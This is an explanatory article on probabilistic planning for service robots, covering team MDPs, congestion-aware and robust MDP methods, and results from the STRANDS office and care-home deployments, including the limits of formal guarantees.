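Faruq (2021) developed the team MDP, along with a sampling-based search and a method that allocates tasks by auction, in *Verified Multi-Robot Planning Under Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Parker, Hawes, Lacerda and Tim Miller. The 2024 journal paper compares the team MDP with auctions and changes its objective. One locked room makes the probability of completing every task zero, so the program now maximises the expected number of tasks completed before any robot breaks the safety rule. This keeps the team working, but it reverses the priorities of the single-robot planner, because the program now chooses the plan that completes more tasks on average, even if that plan can never complete them all.

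The 2024 version also allows actions with several outcomes. The program chooses each robot's next action on the assumption that the robots earlier in the sequence will finish in their most probable final states. This assumption can be wrong, so the program replans from any situation in which no robot has an action left. It then computes the expected number of completed tasks for the joint policy the robots will actually follow, so the guarantee does not depend on the assumption.

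In simulated warehouses, grids and an office, usually with four robots and four tasks, the team MDP generally needed less computation than auctions and completed about as many tasks. Its advantage in computation grew with the number of places where robots could fail, up to about tenfold. But the tests made failure very likely. By default, 90% of locations could disable a robot, with probability 0.2 on each visit, so a robot would survive ten visits to such locations only 11% of the time. Auctions were faster when there were few failure locations, which is probably closer to the situation of a fleet that rarely breaks down.

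### Congestion and timing

The team MDP does not model how long actions take. Its robots act in lock-step, so a 15-second move and a 90-second move each count as one step, and the guarantee does not cover deadlines. Hawes and Lacerda have since worked on timing with other colleagues. *Decision-Making under Uncertainty for Multi-Robot Systems* (Lacerda, Gautier and colleagues) describes several of the resulting methods. One treats the robots as interchangeable and records only how many are in each place. Three robots on 100 locations then have 171,700 arrangements instead of a million, but the user cannot assign a task to a particular robot. *Formal and scalable multi-robot coordination methods for long horizon tasks with time uncertainty* (Azevedo, Lima and colleagues, 2025) is a recent paper on timing that Lacerda and Hawes co-wrote.

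Charlie Street, Pütz and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion-Aware Policy Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems*, plan for robots that delay one another, using learned models of how much crowding slows a robot down. The robots plan in turn, and a "probabilistic reservation table" summarises the plans made so far. The program uses this table to estimate how crowded each passage is likely to be when the next robot gets there. The result is not optimal, because the first robots plan without accounting for the later ones. The Oxford group has tested the approach with up to ten robots. Street, Lacerda and colleagues (2024), in *Right Place, Right Time*, predict where and when new tasks will appear, so that robots can wait nearby. In simulation, this did better than methods that allocate tasks only after they appear. Parker is not an author of any of these papers on timing and congestion, though Street's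 2021 and 2024 papers use PRISM.

The newest result, which did not involve Parker, Hawes or Lacerda, applies the congestion method to a single robot among people. In *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026) present a planner that predicts where each visitor will walk over the next 50 seconds and plans a tour of all the stops on a map. In simulations that replayed recorded movements from a shopping mall, tours of 26 stops took 109 seconds on average, against 132 for a planner that assumed the crowd would stay as it was. The state includes the time, as in the 2017 paper, but the program searches only the promising parts of the model and replans after every move. Limiting planning to three seconds per move barely lengthened the tours. However, the simulation assumes sensors that detect everyone in the building. The planner also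 minimises the expected length of the tour, so it cannot give the probability that the robot will finish by a deadline, such as a museum's closing time.

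## What did the deployments show, and what does a guarantee assure?

All of these methods need an estimate of how likely each move is to fail. A designer could guess these probabilities, but a robot that works in one building for months can measure them.

### Learning from every move

Before a deployment, the researchers build a floor plan from the robot's laser scans and place the nodes of the topological map by hand, for example on either side of a door or next to a desk. Each edge between nodes has a label for the type of movement it needs, such as ordinary driving, passing through a narrow doorway or docking at the charging station. Whenever the robot tries to travel along an edge, its software records whether the robot arrived and how long the attempt took.

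A plain average of these records would hide the building's routines. *Now or later?* (Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues, 2015) instead models the success of each move as a combination of repeating patterns, such as daily and weekly cycles. Suppose a door is open 60% of the time overall, but nearly always at noon and hardly ever at 7 p.m. An average gives a probability of 0.6 at both times, whereas the periodic model gives a high one at noon and a low one at 7 p.m. In long-term data from two offices, the periodic model predicted the outcomes of actions better than a static one.

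When a task arrives, the program builds an MDP from the predictions for a particular time. In an example from Lacerda and colleagues, a robot attempting the move from v3 to v4 at 9 a.m. arrives with probability 0.7, ends up at v0 with probability 0.2 and gets stuck with probability 0.1. At lunchtime, when the area is crowded, it arrives with probability 0.6 and gets stuck with probability 0.4, and the expected time rises from 8.5 to 12 seconds.

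The MDP uses the probabilities that hold when the task starts and keeps them fixed until it ends. The states therefore don't need to include the time, which keeps the model small. But if a task starts at 11:55 and runs into lunch, the policy is still based on the morning's probabilities.

The probabilities also depend on what the researchers count as a success. Marc Hanheide's lecture slides, *Long-Term Autonomy*, reproduce a page on which Pulido Fentanes and colleagues compute a robot's chance of reaching either of two nodes at different times of day. The chance is higher when people are likely to be in the office, because a stuck robot asks for help and the researchers do not count a rescue as a failure. In the 2019 example, needing human help does count as a failure.

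### Months in offices and a care home

The team used these methods in STRANDS, an EU-funded project on robots that run for weeks without expert help. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports on the first four deployments. At Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a care home in Vienna, a robot guided visitors, displayed information and helped with walking therapy. For the security company G4S, a robot checked fire exits and looked for unusual objects and movements.

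| Deployment | Distance | Tasks completed | Longest run | Total running time | Share of working hours spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 27.9 km | 1,985 | 7 d 3 h | 20 d 19 h | 39% |
| Security, 2014 | 20.6 km | 963 | 6 d 19 h | 21 d 0 h | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 23.4 km | 865 | 15 d 6 h | 27 d 8 h | 54% |
| Security, 2015 | 44.3 km | 4,631 | 28 d 0 h | 35 d 3 h | 51% |

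A run ends when the system fails beyond recovery or an expert has to intervene unexpectedly. Hawes and colleagues believe the 28-day run was the longest by any indoor service robot capable of several tasks. The CoBots, an earlier group of four office robots, had travelled much farther (1,006 km), but their 3,199 runs averaged 23 minutes, while the 43 STRANDS runs averaged 58 hours. These figures measure endurance, and Hawes and colleagues note that they do not measure service quality.

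In 2015 the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures, and 900 succeeded. An attempt counted as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre. Many were repeat attempts during the same incident. After a bumper contact, the robot had to ask someone to push it free. When it was stuck on carpet, it tried driving its motors faster, which worked 16 times out of 263.

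The learned MDP helped the robots avoid such places, since the policy favoured quick, reliable edges. The overview describes the MDP as a way to plan routes to a single target, while a separate scheduler decided which task to do when. Lacerda and colleagues later cited the deployments as evidence that robots need to reason explicitly about uncertainty. However, Hawes and colleagues report no comparison with a robot that lacked the learned model, and they attribute the improvement from 2014 to 2015 to sturdier software. A robot that avoids an edge after a few failures also collects little new data about it, so it may not find out that the edge has become passable.

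Periodic models also guided where and when a care-home robot offered its information screen. The results Hanheide presents for 2016 cover 43 days and 1,770 offers, of which people accepted 760. The success rate rose significantly over the period, though people may also have grown used to the robot. One model made the obvious mistake of predicting that the cafeteria would be busy every two to three hours all night. The robot had observed four busy periods a day there but had no data from the night.

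By 2019, Lacerda and colleagues had counted more than eight months of running time in the project's later years, with deployments lasting up to four months. The Oxford Robotics Institute gives a total of more than a year, presumably because it includes other deployments.

### A delivery in Milton Keynes

The largest site was the Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. It covered more than 2,000 square metres, and the map had 94 nodes. At four doors, the robot had to wait for someone to hold the door open.

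Lacerda and colleagues describe a delivery task there. The robot drives to the sender, asks for the item and waits for the sender to put it in a basket and press a button on the screen. It then takes the item to the receiver. If the receiver does not collect it in time, the robot brings it back to the sender. Finally it drives to one of several waiting places, so that it does not linger awkwardly beside the last person it served. The formula is

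F( (retrieved = 0 ∨ delivered = 1 ∨ returned = 1) ∧ F waiting )

where "waiting" means that the robot is at a waiting place. The other three variables are −1 before the robot has tried the step, 0 if the step timed out and 1 if it succeeded. The robot may try each step only once, because it has other work to do.

The designer supplies the map, the definitions of the actions, the formula and a time. One program builds the MDP and another translates it into PRISM's modelling language. PRISM computes the policy, and a third program converts the policy into a form the robot's control software can execute. The robot then carries out one action at a time, matches the result to a state in the model and looks up the next action. For the delivery, the MDP has 10,976 states, and the product has 16,672 states and 48,040 transitions. Building the model and producing an executable policy together take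 under 7 seconds, fast enough to plan a delivery when someone requests it.

The probability of satisfying this formula includes cases where the item never arrives. If the sender never appears, "retrieved" becomes 0, and the robot satisfies the formula by driving to a waiting place. The formula also doesn't require the robot to try the receiver before returning the item. If the model allowed it, the best policy might be to hand the item straight back to the sender, who is standing next to the robot, but the definition of the return action presumably rules this out. If neither the receiver nor the sender takes the item, the formula can no longer be satisfied. Driving to a waiting place then adds no progression, so the robot stays where it is with the item in its basket.

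### The case for guarantees

Most robot planners make a plan and replace it when something unexpected happens. Lacerda and colleagues concede that this approach handles larger problems, but argue that it lacks "the performance guarantees required for safe and robust robot deployment". They see several uses for a guarantee. A scheduler can use the expected time and the chance of success to decide what else fits into the day. The program can also compute where the robot is likely to finish, which helps in planning its next task. Software that monitors the robot can compare its progress with the prediction. Guarantees might also support legal certification of robots.

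A scheduler can work with a rough estimate, since an error may only make the robot late, but certification needs a more accurate one because people's safety may depend on it. The Oxford Robotics Institute gives collisions and driving down steps as examples of what a safety guarantee should exclude. But a topological map contains only places and moves between them. A formula can forbid the robot to enter v8, but it cannot forbid a collision on the way to v9 unless the designer adds collisions to the model. In the 2015 deployments, the robots logged 325 recovery attempts after bumper contacts.

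### Testing the promise

A guarantee is a proof about the model, so it holds in the building only as far as the model is accurate. The success probability of 0.729 in the three-room example depends on each door being open with probability 0.9. If the true figure for each door is 0.8, PRISM's calculation is still correct for the model, but the robot completes the task with probability 0.8³ = 0.512.

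An error of that size is easy to make. Suppose a robot has checked a door 20 times and found it open 18 times. The best estimate is 0.9, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. The model also treats the doors as independent, which they may not be if, for example, the occupants tend to be away on the same days. Without independence, the chance that all three doors are open could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, even if each door is open exactly 90% of the time.

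The model also assumes that the robot's skills work as described. The door check must report "open" if and only if the door is open, and the robot takes the sender's button press to mean that the item is in the basket. The model leaves out computer and motor failures. This matters little for a short errand. In 2015, seven runs ended in 62 days, so the risk of such a failure was probably below 1% during a ten-minute task, but it would be substantial over a mission lasting several days.

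A guarantee can be tested by comparing the guaranteed probability of success with how often the robot succeeded. For the delivery task, Lacerda and colleagues report the size of the model and the planning time, but not how many deliveries succeeded or the guaranteed probability. The STRANDS overview gives running times, task counts and recoveries, but no guaranteed probabilities. Pulido Fentanes and colleagues come closest, because they checked predictions against recorded outcomes, but only for single actions. Their figures for a whole task at different times of day are the model's predictions. Small errors in single actions can add up to a large error over a task, as the doors show.

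A comparison for whole tasks would not need an unusual amount of data. A robot with a success probability of 0.729 would succeed in about 73 of 100 attempts at the three-room task, and one with a probability of 0.512 would succeed in about 51. Chance would rarely shift either count by more than ten. The STRANDS robots completed 8,444 tasks in their first four deployments.

### Planning for the worst case

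An office robot can improve a poor estimate by collecting more data. This is harder in some of the places where the researchers have since worked, because a robot can't spend months in a dangerous area finding out which routes fail. The Oxford Robotics Institute describes plans to include radiation and underwater currents in the models, and to demonstrate radiation-aware monitoring in trials at the Fire Service College. Parker also worked on software for an unmanned undersea vehicle in PRINCESS, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA.

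Researchers call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge "epistemic", to distinguish it from chance. A robust MDP represents it by giving each action a set of possible probabilities instead of a single value. The program then looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case. To maximise the probability of reaching a goal, value iteration becomes

V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

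where P(s′) is a possible probability that the action ends at s′. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain, ordinary value iteration extends in this way if the sets are "(s,a)-rectangular", meaning that the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for another. Parker is a co-author of this survey.

Suppose each of the three doors is open with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. The probability of completing the task is then 0.8³ = 0.512 in the worst case and 0.95³ = 0.857 in the best. The robust guarantee is therefore "at least 0.512", which holds even if each door's actual probability is 0.8.

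The robust approach can also change the policy. Suppose one route has an estimated success probability of 0.90, but the true value could be as low as 0.70. Another route has an estimate of 0.85 and a lowest possible value of 0.83. An ordinary planner chooses the first route, but a robust planner chooses the second because its worst case is better.

The drawback of this protection is that a scheduler can do less with "at least 0.512" than with 0.729, and if the robot knows almost nothing about a door, the guaranteed probability is close to zero. The guarantee also depends on the intervals containing the true values. If each of the three has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all three do may be as low as 85%. A map with 94 nodes needs many more intervals, so each must be wider to give the same overall confidence. If the designer left something out of the model, such as robots getting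 stuck on carpets, the worst case doesn't account for it either.

Parker, Hawes and Lacerda taught a course, "Model Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making", at the 2023 European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence (ESSAI). Version 4.8 of PRISM, released the same year, can verify MDPs with interval probabilities. Parker has since worked with other colleagues on learning provably robust policies for environments whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters (TACAS 2025) and on robust factored MDPs (AAAI 2026). A factored MDP describes each state by several variables, as the office robot's model does with its location and the condition of each door. Researchers are also extending worst-case planning to robots that can observe only part of their situation, as in *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026).

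Sometimes even an interval is hard to justify, for example when the outcome depends on what a person decides to do. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Parker co-wrote, allows an action to lead to a set of states without assigning probabilities within the set. In its example, a robot on a map of hexagonal cells tries to move forward. It has a 0.8 probability of ending up in one of two cells, depending on its exact position, which its sensors cannot determine, and a 0.1 probability of drifting into each of two other cells.

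Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot completes its task with probability 0.9 from one of the first two cells, 0.6 from the other, and 0.5 from either cell it might drift into. The worst-case probability of success after moving forward is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. Yu and colleagues' method accepts any LTL formula, including those for tasks that never end, such as permanent surveillance. They tested it on the hexagonal map rather than in a building.

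On his personal web page, Parker says he is particularly interested in methods for "establishing the correctness and robustness of AI-based systems", which could apply to robots among other systems. He also says he is working on measuring epistemic uncertainty, especially in systems that learn. In the abstract of his 2025 Safe and Trusted AI tutorial, *Verified Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, he promises "rigorous mathematical guarantees" of safety, reliability or efficiency. In April 2025, Parker announced a project with the computer scientist Nobuko Yoshida, funded by the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).
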